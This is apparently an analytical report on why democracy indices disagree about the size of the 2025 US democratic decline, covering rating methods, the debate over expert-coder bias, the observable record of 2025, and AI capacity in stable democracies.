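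The Indian government rejects these ratings. In 2021 it called Freedom House's downgrade "misleading, incorrect and misplaced" and pointed out that parties opposed to Modi governed many Indian states after winning free elections. In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, writing for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, argued that the indices rely on a few unidentified experts who answer subjective questions. They found it implausible that India should score about as badly as during the Emergency of 1975–1977, when the government jailed opponents and suspended civil liberties. The complaint about anonymity is partly fair, because outsiders cannot check who rated India. V-Dem replies that secrecy protects its coders and that its model corrects for unusually strict ones, although the model would not catch a bias that most coders share. Still, the three projects use different raters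 and methods, and all found a decline. The government's point about elections is a stronger objection to V-Dem's use of the word "autocracy" than to the finding of decline. Modi's party lost its majority in the 2024 election and had to govern with allies, which is hard to reconcile with that word even if the contest was unfair.

### How much AI capacity is in the stable democracies

Erosion is not widespread among the democracies with leading AI developers. Canada, France, Germany and Japan are stable on all three ratings, apart from small movements and changes of label. South Korea has largely recovered. Israel has weaker scores and a dispute over its courts, but only some of the ratings show a decline. Britain's decline is narrow and appears mainly in one project's data. None of the seven has declined nearly as much as the United States did in 2025.

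Data on a wider set of democracies show a similar pattern. The EIU found that more than 85 percent of full and flawed democracies other than the United States kept or improved their scores in 2025. Freedom House reports that 76 of the 87 countries it rated "free" for 2005 have kept that rating ever since.

However, the stable countries have little of the AI capacity. Stanford's list of notable models for 2025 includes 58 from the United States and these seven countries, and 50 of those are American. Canada and France have one each, and Germany and Japan have none, so the four most stable democracies produced about 3 percent of the total. Canada, Japan and the European Union together attracted about $71 billion in private AI investment from 2013 to 2024, roughly 15 percent of the American figure.

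Google DeepMind's work in London could change this picture, but its American ownership leaves British institutions with only partial control over what it builds.

Adding South Korea to the stable group raises the group's share of notable models from 3 to 12 percent. South Korea accounts for five of the group's seven models, and its president tried to impose martial law only two years ago.

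## Why the ratings disagree about the size of the American decline

All four main ratings of American democracy fell after 2024, but by different amounts. On a common scale of 100 points, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell 18 points in 2025, while the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) lowered its score by only 2. The raters largely agree about what happened, and much of the gap comes from how they turn events into numbers.

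### The declines on one scale

In the table below, one point is 1% of a rating's full scale. The figures for the three annual ratings come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. The Bright Line Watch figures cover November 2024 to the turn of 2026.

| Rating | Fall from 2024 to 2025, in points | The same fall as a share of the earlier score | Fall from 2015 to 2025, in points | Fall since 2005, in points |
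|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem LDI | 18 | 24% | 28 | 22 |
| Bright Line Watch | 9 | 13% | began in 2017 | began in 2017 |
| Freedom House | 3 | 3.6% | 9 | 12 |
| EIU | 2 | 2.5% | 4 | 6 (since 2006) |

V-Dem's widely quoted "24 percent" is the 0.18 fall in the American score divided by the earlier score of 0.75. As a share of the whole scale, the fall is 18 percent. Both figures are correct, but the relative one depends on a country's starting score. The same 0.18 fall would be about 20 percent for Denmark, which scores 0.88, and 45 percent for a country at 0.40. Venezuela, at 0.04, would fall 50 percent by dropping to Nicaragua's 0.02, although the two countries are almost equally undemocratic.

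Press coverage often mixes percentage changes with point changes. The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* gives V-Dem's fall as 24 percent and Freedom House's as a dip from 84 to 81. A reader who compares 24 with 3 will think the ratings are further apart than they are. V-Dem's score fell by 18 points and Freedom House's by 3, which are declines of 24 percent and 3.6 percent.

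Even on a common scale, a point means something different in each rating. Canada, for example, gets 97 out of 100 from Freedom House, the equivalent of 91 from the EIU and 74 from V-Dem. V-Dem spreads the established democracies over a wider range, so the same decline can take more points off a country's V-Dem score.

The gap also depends on the period. The decline V-Dem recorded was six times Freedom House's in 2025, about three times over ten years, and less than twice since 2005. The gap is smaller since 2005 partly because V-Dem's American score was only 0.79 that year, before it rose to 0.85 in 2008. But the two projects also disagree about when American democracy declined, at least as much as about how far. Freedom House recorded a quarter of its twenty-year decline in 2025, and V-Dem recorded more than four-fifths.

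### What each rating counts

Freedom House aims to assess individuals' rights and freedoms rather than government performance itself. The weakness of Congress therefore mainly affects one of its 25 questions, whether elected officials determine policy. The United States had 3 points on that question for 2024, so it could have lost at most 3.

In V-Dem's index, by contrast, legislative constraints make up a third of the liberal component. Their fall from 0.86 to 0.61 would alone have lowered the LDI by about 5 points. Even the worst possible score for Congress would have lowered Freedom House's rating by less.

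Corruption accounts for one of the three points the United States lost with Freedom House, but V-Dem measures it in a separate index that is not part of the LDI. The gap on the subjects that both ratings cover is therefore slightly wider than the totals suggest.

The EIU gives two-fifths of its weight to political participation and political culture, and neither score changed in 2025. Without those two categories, the American score would have fallen by 3.4 points instead of 2. That is still far less than 18 points, so the EIU's choice of categories explains only a small part of why it shows such a mild decline.

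### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a country has four institutions, its elections, press, courts and parliament, and each scores 0.9. Parliament then stops supervising the government, and its score drops to 0.5. Nothing else changes. The country's total depends on how a rater combines the four scores:

| Method | Before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four scores | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 |
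| Product of the four scores | 0.66 | 0.36 | 29 |
| Midpoint between the two | 0.78 | 0.58 | 20 |

If a rater averages the component scores, parliament counts for a quarter of the total, so the total falls by a quarter of parliament's loss. If the rater multiplies the scores instead, the total falls by 44 percent, as parliament's own score does, and the same event looks almost three times as serious.

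Freedom House and the EIU add up their component scores. V-Dem both adds and multiplies, first when it builds its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and again when it combines that index with the liberal component. A rough estimate from V-Dem's published scores is that the American score would have fallen from about 0.91 to 0.82 if V-Dem had used only the additive half of the EDI formula and averaged the result equally with the liberal component. This 9-point drop is half the official one. By this estimate, multiplication accounts for 9 of the 15 points that separate V-Dem from Freedom House.

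A good argument for multiplying is that institutions depend on each other. Journalists who expose wrongdoing achieve less if Congress will not investigate it, and an average does not reflect that. But Coppedge and colleagues say they gave the two methods equal weight because they had no strong reason to prefer either. The weighting affects the size of the measured American change but not its direction.

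### Starting from last year's score

Freedom House starts from the previous year's score and changes it only in whole points, which probably kept its measure of the American decline small. It described serious problems in 2025 with media freedom, judicial independence, academic freedom, due process and electoral rules, but left all five scores unchanged. If it had taken one point off each, the American total would have fallen by 8 points instead of 3, to 76. This rough estimate is probably too harsh, since some of the problems were not new and others may not have justified a full point. But a fall of 8 would be close to the 9 points recorded by Bright Line Watch and the 9 that V-Dem's scores give without multiplication.

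V-Dem's model can register smaller changes than Freedom House's scoring can. If two of five coders lower their answer by one step, V-Dem's estimate can fall slightly. With the same disagreement, Freedom House would have to either lower the score by a full point or leave it unchanged.

The earlier record supports this explanation. The Freedom House score stayed at 83 from 2020 to 2023, while V-Dem's LDI rose from 0.73 to 0.79. The EIU score was 7.85 every year from 2021 to 2024. The yearly changes between 2015 and 2024, counting both rises and falls, add up to 22 points for V-Dem, 8 for Freedom House and 2 for the EIU. V-Dem's score moved the most even before Donald Trump's second term, and it recovered the most under Joe Biden. This makes it less likely that its large drop in 2025 reflects only a harsher view of Trump.

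### Separate raters and committees

V-Dem's coders work independently and never have to agree with each other. According to V-Dem's steering committee, a considerable fall in an indicator typically means that several of them saw the same deterioration. Freedom House, by contrast, holds review meetings, which probably filter out some large or poorly documented changes and may also make participants more cautious.

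The results fit this account. Bright Line Watch also surveys people separately, and it found a fall three times as large as Freedom House's. But this is weak evidence, because V-Dem and Bright Line Watch both rely mainly on academics, and a shift in their mood could produce the same pattern.

### The dates of the ratings

V-Dem's steering committee says its scores describe the situation on December 31, whereas Freedom House considers events throughout the calendar year. This difference in timing probably mattered little in 2025, because many of the most important changes began early in the year and continued to the end.

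The choice of survey dates affects the size of the decline much more for Bright Line Watch. Its rating fell by 14 points between November 2024 and April 2025, but the drop from November 2024 is 9 points if measured to the turn of the year and 7 if measured to July 2026.

The gap between the ratings also depends on the starting year. In 2024, V-Dem lowered the American score by 4 points, and Freedom House raised it by 1. V-Dem cites threats against the media during the campaign. Freedom House describes an election that mostly went smoothly, with widely accepted results and no high-profile attempt to overturn them. Measured from 2023 instead of 2024, the American score fell by 22 points in V-Dem's ratings and by only 2 in Freedom House's.

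The main election scores in all three annual ratings did not change in 2025, so elections do not explain that year's gap between the ratings. Freedom House still gave full marks to the most recent presidential and congressional elections. The 2026 midterms could therefore change all three ratings.

### Why ranks mislead

V-Dem's ranking of the United States fell from 20th to 51st, and the EIU's fell from 28th to 34th. V-Dem's drop was nine times as large as the EIU's by score but only about five times as large by rank, because the country fell three places in the EIU's ranking for each point it lost and fewer than two in V-Dem's.

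A rank depends on how tightly other countries are packed together. In the V-Dem scores that Nord and colleagues published, these are the countries around the United States:

| Rank | Country | LDI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | Croatia | 0.59 |
| 47 | Slovenia | 0.59 |
| 48 | Israel | 0.59 |
| 49 | Panama | 0.58 |
| 50 | Slovakia | 0.57 |
| 51 | United States | 0.57 |
| 52 | Greece | 0.57 |
| 53 | Colombia | 0.56 |

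The United States' rank in V-Dem's data is more accurately described as somewhere between the low 40s and the low 60s than as 51st. At the top of V-Dem's 68 percent interval, 0.62, the country would be level with Malta in 43rd place. At the bottom, 0.51, it would be level with Lesotho in 62nd. The best estimates for 46th and 53rd place differ by 0.03, much less than the margin of error for the United States alone.

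V-Dem's own publications give the United States different ranks on the EDI. The steering committee lists it as 46th, and Nord and colleagues list it as 47th. The difference is meaningless because eight countries have a rounded score of 0.74. In the LDI table, ten countries share a score of 0.10 but are ranked from 141st to 150th.

The same problem affects comparisons among rich democracies. Pew Research Center notes that the United States now scores below every other member of the G7. The gap to Canada, which scores 0.74, is well outside the usual margin of error, but the gap to Italy, which scores 0.64, is less certain. If the errors in the American and Italian scores are independent and roughly normal, there is about a one-in-five chance that American democracy is really at or above Italy's level.

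A country's rank can also change because of other countries, as Germany's did in the EIU's ranking for 2025. This doesn't cast doubt on V-Dem's finding of an American decline, but the 31-place fall in rank adds very little to it.

### The comparison with 1965

Nord and colleagues write that American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level, and many news reports repeated the claim. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that year, banning racial discrimination in voting. Until then, Southern states had kept many Black citizens from the polls.

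The claim is true of the total score, but the parts look very different. Nord and colleagues do not list the component scores for 1965. They do say when each component was last as low as it is today, which is enough for a rough comparison:

| Part of the LDI | Score in 2025 | Compared with 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.61 | Worse now, the lowest in over 100 years |
| Judicial constraints | 0.84 | Worse now, the lowest since 1900 |
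| Freedom of expression | 0.73 | Worse now, the lowest since the end of the Second World War |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.82 | Similar, at the level of the late 1960s |
| Elections, suffrage and freedom of association | 0.90 or higher | Better now, taken together |

The last row follows from arithmetic. If Congress, the courts and the press all scored higher in 1965 than in 2025, and equality before the law was about the same, the totals could be equal only if elections, voting rights or freedom of association scored lower in 1965. For example, if the liberal component was 0.85 in 1965, the EDI that year would have to be about 0.67, compared with an EDI of 0.74 today, to produce an LDI of 0.57.

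In 1965, the United States had fairly strong checks on the president but denied many citizens the vote. By 2025, nearly all adult citizens could vote, but checks on the president were much weaker. The equal totals also don't show who is affected. The failures of the early 1960s mainly harmed Black Americans, while a Congress that does not supervise the president leaves everyone less protected, although some groups, such as immigrants, are much more exposed than others.

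The two problems also need different remedies. Congress could address the exclusion of Black voters by passing a law for the federal government to enforce. It is less clear who could remedy the current decline, because the score for Congress has fallen further than that of any other institution.

Nord and colleagues themselves reject the idea that the country has returned to the civil rights era and say its present faults are fundamentally different. The New Republic also mentions that Black people and women lacked full democratic rights in 1965. But the year 1965 is easier to remember than these qualifications, and a reader who sees only the headline could reasonably conclude that voting rights have collapsed.

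The exact year is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues say that the American score at the end of Trump's first term, 0.73, matched the 1976 score. The score therefore rose by about 16 points between 1965 and 1976, and the interval around the 2025 estimate covers a large part of that rise. V-Dem's steering committee says only that the new scores are in the range of the 1960s and 1970s. The data support that range better than a single year.

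### Two V-Dem texts on the same data

In March 2026, V-Dem's steering committee released a statement with the new data, and the V-Dem Institute published the much longer *Democracy Report 2026*. Both give the same American scores and state that the one-year fall was the country's largest since 1789, but they describe the fall differently.

The committee calls the American declines "considerable one-year drops," gives the margins of error, and explains that the election scores still describe 2024. Nord and colleagues write that the score "plummeted" and that American democracy is being "dismantled" at a speed "unprecedented in modern history." They say that legislative constraints lost "one-third" of their value, but the fall from 0.86 to 0.61 is a loss of 29 percent.

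The most important difference is over the claim about speed. The committee counted 36 larger one-year falls, which contradicts the broadest version of that claim. The claim makes more sense if it is limited to elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power, as it is in one of the report's headings. Even then, the main evidence is a chart comparing the United States with five prominent cases, Hungary, India, Russia, Serbia and Turkey. Showing that the American decline was the fastest of its kind would require comparing it with every such case.

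The texts also describe the rest of the world differently. The committee says that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Nord and colleagues lead with the finding that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level. Both can be true, because the second figure weights countries by population, so India counts for far more than Denmark. When every country counts equally, their figures put the world back at its 1995 level, 10 percent below the 2012 peak.

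A disclaimer near the front of the report says that the authors are responsible for its content and that its views are not an official position of the V-Dem project, the steering committee or the institute. News coverage rarely mentions this. The New Republic, for example, quotes the report's phrases "most dramatic decline in American history" and "rapid and aggressive concentration of powers in the presidency" as V-Dem's conclusions. The committee's figures support the first phrase. The second is the authors' interpretation, which the thousands of experts who supplied V-Dem's data did not endorse, though it may well be right.

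## The dispute over bias in expert ratings

All the main ratings of American democracy depend at least partly on expert judgment. If experts have become more pessimistic, their scores could fall faster than democracy itself. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little of Berkeley and Anne Meng of the University of Virginia made the best-known version of this argument, which was about democracy worldwide. Researchers have since tested it in several ways and found no sign of a large bias, but a modest one remains possible.

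### What Little and Meng counted

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng reason that leaders who undermine democracy mostly want to stay in power. Banning opposition parties, controlling the media and putting loyalists in charge of elections should all help a ruling party win, so if democracy were declining worldwide, ruling parties should be losing less often.

That has not happened. Ruling parties lost about a third of elections in the 2000s, and the rate has shown no clear trend since. Winning presidents' vote shares and winning parties' shares of seats have generally fallen since 1980, so winners have become less dominant. Little and Meng's other indicators give a similar picture:

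- **Term limits.** Between 2000 and 2018, term limits barred leaders from running again in 234 cases. The leaders made a serious attempt to get around the limit in 60 of them and succeeded in 34. There was no clear trend, and no attempt took place in a full democracy.
- **Constitutional rules.** The share of countries with presidential term limits has been flat in recent decades. The share with rules for dismissing or replacing a leader has risen slightly.
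- **Multiparty elections.** An index of whether several parties can legally compete rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and has been stable since.
- **Attacks on journalists.** The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

Only the jailings have clearly worsened. Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators, excluding attacks on journalists, and found that the world's 2020 score was close to its highest ever.

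They argue that the evidence does not support claims of a massive *global* decline in democracy. They accept that democracy has eroded in Hungary and Venezuela, and they take no position on the United States under Donald Trump.

A stable world average is compatible with severe erosion in the United States. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) for the United States fell by 0.18 in 2025, which lowers the average across 179 countries by only 0.001. Even if it were proven that experts have exaggerated the global decline, the American score could still be right.

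### How a change in standards could look like a decline

Little and Meng's model of coder bias comes down to one equation:

change in the average score = real change + change in the bias that coders share

A bias toward harshness does not affect the trend if it stays the same every year, but if coders become harsher over time, the average rating falls even when nothing has changed in the countries they rate.

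This could happen for several reasons. Mobile phones and social media have made abuses easier to discover. Experts may also see democratic erosion in more places because they read more about it in the news. Little and Meng show that *New York Times* articles mentioning democratic backsliding or erosion became much more common in the 2010s, but a real decline would also have produced more articles. Many experts live in the United States, and worries about Trump may have made them look for the same pattern elsewhere. The experts who volunteer to rate countries may also be the most worried.

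Something similar may have happened with measures of human rights. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become better at finding abuses, which made governments' records look worse than they were.

V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are harsher than their colleagues. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, whose group includes leaders of V-Dem, acknowledge in their reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, that the model would probably miss a shift shared by all of a country's coders. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new coders to score selected dates going back to 1900, hoping that a longer view will make them less sensitive to recent news.

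Little and Meng also consider whether leaders have switched to subtler methods that are hard to count. They doubt it, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more elections. But leaders can attempt manipulation and still lose. Trump lost in 2020 and tried to overturn the result, and Jair Bolsonaro attacked Brazil's institutions for years before losing in 2022. It is important that erosion did not keep either leader in power, but it could still have taken place.

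### Gaps in the observable data

Freedom House replies that Little and Meng looked mostly at elections, the part of democracy that has changed least. Its own scores for elections have also been fairly stable since the mid-2000s. Most of the decline it records is in freedom of expression, the rule of law and the freedom to organize. The two sets of findings are therefore less contradictory than they seem.

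Freedom House also warns that counts can mislead. The Committee to Protect Journalists, whose figures Little and Meng use, recorded 31 journalists killed in Russia before 2010 and six afterward, even though media freedom there became much worse in the later period.

Knutsen and colleagues found that two of the twelve indicators are missing in a typical country and year, and that at least a quarter are missing in 43 percent of cases. Little and Meng average the remaining indicators, which produces some strange scores. China got a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four indicators had data and China met all four on paper. Turkey got its highest score in 1980, the year the army seized power.

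The index works no better for the United States. Only seven indicators have data, and six of them are always at their maximum, so the score depends entirely on whether the ruling party lost the last election. It is 1.00 if the party lost and 0.86 if it won. The Democrats' defeat in 2024 would therefore give the United States a score of 1.00 for 2025.

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng make two fair points in reply. They say that they built the index to summarize world trends and had warned against using it for single countries, and that none of their critics disputes the main finding, that electoral competition has not declined.

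However, missing data could also distort Little and Meng's world average. Knutsen and colleagues found that data are more often missing for countries whose V-Dem scores are falling, so the average may leave out some of the worst cases. This objection is somewhat circular, because it uses V-Dem's scores to identify the declining countries, and the accuracy of those scores is in dispute.

Coding observable facts also requires judgment. For one of Little and Meng's main sources, a dataset of elections, two people coded some of the same cases. They agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent of the time on the hardest question. A measure can also be consistent but wrong. Knutsen and colleagues point out that everyone would agree on which countries have "democratic" in their names, but that measure would count North Korea as a democracy.

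### Looking for a shift among V-Dem's coders

V-Dem lets coders change their old scores whenever they submit new ones. Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that coders who had become more pessimistic would lower some earlier scores that now seemed too generous. They compared the scores that the same coders had on file in 2019 and 2023. Revisions were very rare, affecting less than 1.4 percent for any indicator in the electoral index, and they were not consistently pessimistic.

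This evidence is weaker than it seems, because revising old scores takes effort and means admitting a mistake. A coder whose standards had risen might grade the new year harshly and leave the earlier scores alone, which would produce the false decline that Little and Meng describe. If the coder had also lowered the old scores, much of that decline would disappear.

The pattern across countries is more convincing. If all coders had become more pessimistic, most countries' scores should have fallen on most questions. But between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's electoral index fell significantly in only 32 countries, rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. In the declining countries, scores for censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, and those for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities fell least often. Shared pessimism should also have made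 year-to-year changes more alike across countries, but they have become less alike.

These results make a uniform shift unlikely, but they do not exclude a bias that affects some countries more than others, such as those that already have a reputation for backsliding. Little and Meng make a similar point in their rejoinder, praising the tests but noting that none directly examines the kind of bias they had proposed.

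### Predicting the scores from observable facts

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts without deciding how much each should count. They gave a machine-learning model 26 facts about each country, such as parties' vote shares and whether power had changed hands. The model learned how these facts corresponded to experts' scores before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. It then predicted the scores for later years from the facts alone. If experts kept the same standards, the predictions should stay close to the actual scores.

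The table shows world averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Index | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's electoral index, actual | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem's electoral index, predicted | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

V-Dem's average began to fall in 2013 and had dropped 0.037 by 2022. The average predicted from observable facts began to fall only in 2018 and dropped 0.011, less than a third as much. The observable facts therefore support a global decline, but Weitzel and colleagues call it slight and suggest that "stasis" describes the world better than "backsliding."

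The gap between prediction and score could mean that V-Dem's coders became too harsh, or that the 26 facts don't reflect real damage. The gaps are among the largest in Hungary, India and Turkey, where scores fell much further than predicted. Little and Meng themselves accept that Hungarian democracy has eroded, so the facts probably don't capture all of the damage there. If all coders had become harsher, gaps should have appeared in many more countries.

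Freedom House does worse in this test because its average fell after 2005 while the predictions kept rising until 2017. Weitzel and colleagues suspect a change in how Freedom House worked. Around 2006 it reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and by the 2023 report it had 128. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that its scores are probably not a reliable guide to change over time. If its standards tightened, that could explain part of the American decline it recorded before 2016, which hardly appears in V-Dem's scores.

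This method reveals little about the American decline in 2025. Most of the 26 facts concern elections, so if a government silences critics between elections, the model detects it only after the next election result.

### An experiment on V-Dem's coders

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the supposed cause directly by asking 334 of V-Dem's own coders how democracy had changed over the past decade, both in the world and in the country each coder knew best. They also asked about restaurants in that country, a subject that should be unrelated to democracy.

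A random half of the coders answered the question about the world first, so that global trends would be on their minds when they turned to their own country. The other half answered it after the local questions. In the results below, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 means no change and 1 means a substantial improvement:

| Trend in the coder's main country | Local questions first | World question first | Difference (95 percent interval) |
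|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the world first made coders significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants but not about local democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as evidence that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgments in their own field.

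That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Coders did rate local democracy slightly lower after the world question, and the interval includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant either. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on democracy ratings, but it was too small to be more than weak evidence against a modest one. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05, and an 87 percent chance of detecting one of 0.10.

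The treatment was also very mild. It gave coders no new information and only reminded them of something most already believed, since 88 percent thought global democracy had declined. Years of alarming news could have a much stronger effect than one survey question. Only about 20 percent of eligible coders took part, although those who did were no more likely than others to work on a declining country or to have recorded steep declines.

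Marquardt and colleagues also compared the survey answers with the scores the same people had given for V-Dem. Among coders of the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world recorded larger declines, but the relationship was weak. On the indicators in the LDI, the trend recorded by the most optimistic coders was 0.09 higher than that recorded by the most pessimistic, where 1 is the full length of an indicator's scale. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

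A relationship of 0.09 could in principle account for all of the decline these coders recorded, or for only a small part of it, depending on the correct answer about the world. The average coder's view of the world was 0.18 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the correct answer was "no change," or 0.5, coders were too pessimistic by 0.32, which could have lowered the recorded trend by about 0.03 (0.32 × 0.09). The average decline they recorded on the same indicators was also about 0.03. If the correct answer was "slightly declined," or 0.25, bias could have lowered the trend by less than 0.01. The relationship may not be causal at all, since a coder who sees decline at home may assume that the rest of the world is similar.

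An effect of this size matters for the small global decline but is too small to explain the large American one. V-Dem's indicator of whether the US Congress investigates the executive fell by about a third of its scale between 2023 and 2025. That is more than ten times the drop that global pessimism could explain, even under the least favorable assumptions.

### Partisanship among American experts

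In ratings of the United States, dislike of Trump is a more plausible source of bias than general pessimism about the world. V-Dem recruits mostly local coders, many of them academics, and American academics lean heavily Democratic. Trump and many of his supporters regard universities as politically hostile, so they have reason to distrust ratings that depend on professors.

Bright Line Watch has looked for bias in its own results. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, most of whom belong to the group, used its surveys from 2017 to mid-2023 in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*. They reasoned that if people worried about democracy were more likely to take part, frequent respondents would give lower ratings than occasional ones, but they found no such pattern.

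In October 2022, political scientists who did not use Twitter, where alarm about democracy was common, gave American democracy an average rating of 65 out of 100. Those who used it without regularly posting about democracy gave 68, and those who posted about democracy every week gave 66. If exposure to alarming news caused pessimism, the non-users should have given the highest rating, but they gave the lowest.

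In the 2023 survey, 44 respondents had coded for V-Dem. Experts whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of 13 countries higher than other political scientists did. Experts who had coded, or were willing to, rated all 13 higher than those who were unwilling, and the difference was statistically significant for the United States. V-Dem therefore does not seem to attract unusually pessimistic political scientists. But these comparisons are all between political scientists, so they cannot show whether the profession as a whole is too pessimistic.

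The experts' answers on specific democratic principles correlated closely with those of Democrats in the public, at around 0.8 throughout the period. Their agreement with Republicans was moderate at first, then dropped sharply during Trump's first impeachment and again after the 2020 election. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues think their experts probably lean Democratic, but that Democrats may also have judged some of these questions more accurately than Republicans did.

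Public records can help decide between these explanations for at least two of the questions. After the 2020 election, experts became much more concerned than Republicans about politicians who lose and refuse to concede, and the sitting president was refusing to concede. Republicans became much more concerned about election fraud, but courts and recounts found none on a scale that could have changed the result. The experts' view was closer to the evidence in both cases, although that does not show they are right about everything else.

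There is better evidence of bias in the experts' forecasts, which have tended to be too pessimistic. A wrong forecast doesn't necessarily affect a rating of the present, but forecasts and ratings are hard to separate early in a presidency, as the low rating of February 2025 suggests. V-Dem's score is less exposed to this problem because it describes the end of the year.

Some conservatives also complain that raters overlook abuses by Democratic presidents, and they have real examples. In August 2021, Joe Biden's administration extended a ban on evictions after he admitted that most legal scholars thought it would fail in court. The Supreme Court struck it down weeks later. His Justice Department also prosecuted Trump, his main opponent. A special counsel led those cases, and no public evidence shows that Biden ordered them, but many Republicans saw them as political attacks.

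The ratings give this complaint some support. V-Dem's American score rose under Biden until 2023. When it fell in 2024, V-Dem's report attributed the drop mainly to Trump's threats against the media and to a newspaper owner's decision. Freedom House, by contrast, lowered the American score while Barack Obama was president and did not raise it when Biden replaced Trump. If partisanship drove Freedom House's scores, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

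The declines in V-Dem's 2025 scores are also more selective than one would expect from coders with a general dislike of Trump. Coders sharply lowered their ratings of Congress and the media but did not significantly change those for lower courts' independence, property rights or freedom of movement. Nor did they significantly change their ratings of the executive's respect for the constitution, which a coder who simply wanted to condemn the president would probably have lowered first.

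### What objectivity can mean

The philosopher Sharon Crasnow thinks the dispute relies on too simple an idea of objectivity. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), she distinguishes three meanings of the term. People are objective if they keep their feelings out of their judgments, methods are objective if they reliably limit error, and an account of the world is objective if it gets something right about what it describes.

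A measure can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. V-Dem's coders may have strong political views, but its model and its use of several coders can remove some of the resulting error. Little and Meng's facts leave less room for personal feelings, but their index still gave China a perfect score.

Crasnow compares measuring democracy with the history of measuring temperature. Early scientists had only an unreliable sense of hot and cold, and no correct thermometer to check their instruments against. They started with imperfect instruments and used the results to build better ones. Crasnow argues that a measure of democracy can earn trust in a similar way, if it fits with the rest of what researchers know and do. She calls this *coherence objectivity*.

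Measures can agree because they share the same bias, as V-Dem's and Bright Line Watch's might, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they are accurate. Evidence from courts, auditors and public records is more valuable, because the people who produce it have different jobs and loyalties and have to give reasons.

### The observable record of 2025

In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, but he rehired some of them, and the law did not yet require 30 days' notice. The 2025 firings therefore had a partial precedent, but they weakened a check on the president.

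The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found several times in 2025 that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money Congress had approved. The White House budget office rejects those findings. In 2021, the GAO investigated Biden after Republicans complained that he was holding back money for a border wall, and it found no violation. Because the GAO applied the same law to presidents of both parties, its findings are some of the best evidence that the change in 2025 was real.

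Compliance with court orders is harder to assess. The media investigation that Freedom House cites found frequent resistance, but deciding what counts as resistance takes judgment. Without a similar count for earlier presidents, it is also hard to say how much worse 2025 was. The administration obeyed many other orders, which fits V-Dem's finding that judicial constraints fell much less than legislative ones.

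The prosecutions of Trump's opponents followed a public demand from the president, an important difference from the cases against Trump under Biden. In September 2025 Trump urged his attorney general to act against James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Grand juries indicted Comey within a week and James within three. The courts could still stop Trump, as a judge showed in November by dismissing both cases because the prosecutor's appointment had been unlawful.

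These facts confirm that checks on the president weakened in 2025, particularly those that depend on Congress and on watchdogs inside the government. The size of the decline in V-Dem's ratings cannot be verified this way, because there is no rule for converting a firing or an illegal delay in spending into points on a scale.

The evidence on freedom of expression is more mixed. Assaults on journalists rose in 2025, but arrests fell. The president's lawsuits against newspapers and the Defense Department's restrictions on reporters are also documented. It is much harder to establish whether journalists became less willing to criticize the government. Little and Meng suggest measuring this by using computers to analyze how much criticism appears in the news. Until someone does that for the United States, much of this part of the score will depend on the judgment of a small group of coders. Freedom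 of expression accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in V-Dem's American score in 2025, so bias among those coders could still have made the decline look larger than it was.

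## Whether such declines reverse: earlier cases and the 2026 midterm elections

V-Dem researchers estimate that about 70 percent of the democratic declines of recent decades later reversed. This figure includes autocracies that became a little less repressive and democracies that collapsed before they recovered, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. In the United States, the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and President Donald Trump accepted the result. American voters can evidently still punish a ruling party, but the decline V-Dem recorded in 2025 was in institutions other than elections.

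### How V-Dem dates a decline

V-Dem identifies declines with rules called Episodes of Regime Transformation, which use only the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). A possible episode begins when a country's EDI falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and V-Dem confirms it once the total decline passes 0.1, as Britain's did in 2025. The episode ends when the EDI starts to rise or stays flat for several years, so V-Dem often recognizes the end only in hindsight.

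A decline can end without a recovery. Eleven countries left V-Dem's list of declining countries in the latest report, but Nord and colleagues consider only four of them good news: Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea. Most of the others had settled at a lower level of democracy. Russia's and Turkey's declines also ended, because their rulers had built stable autocracies.

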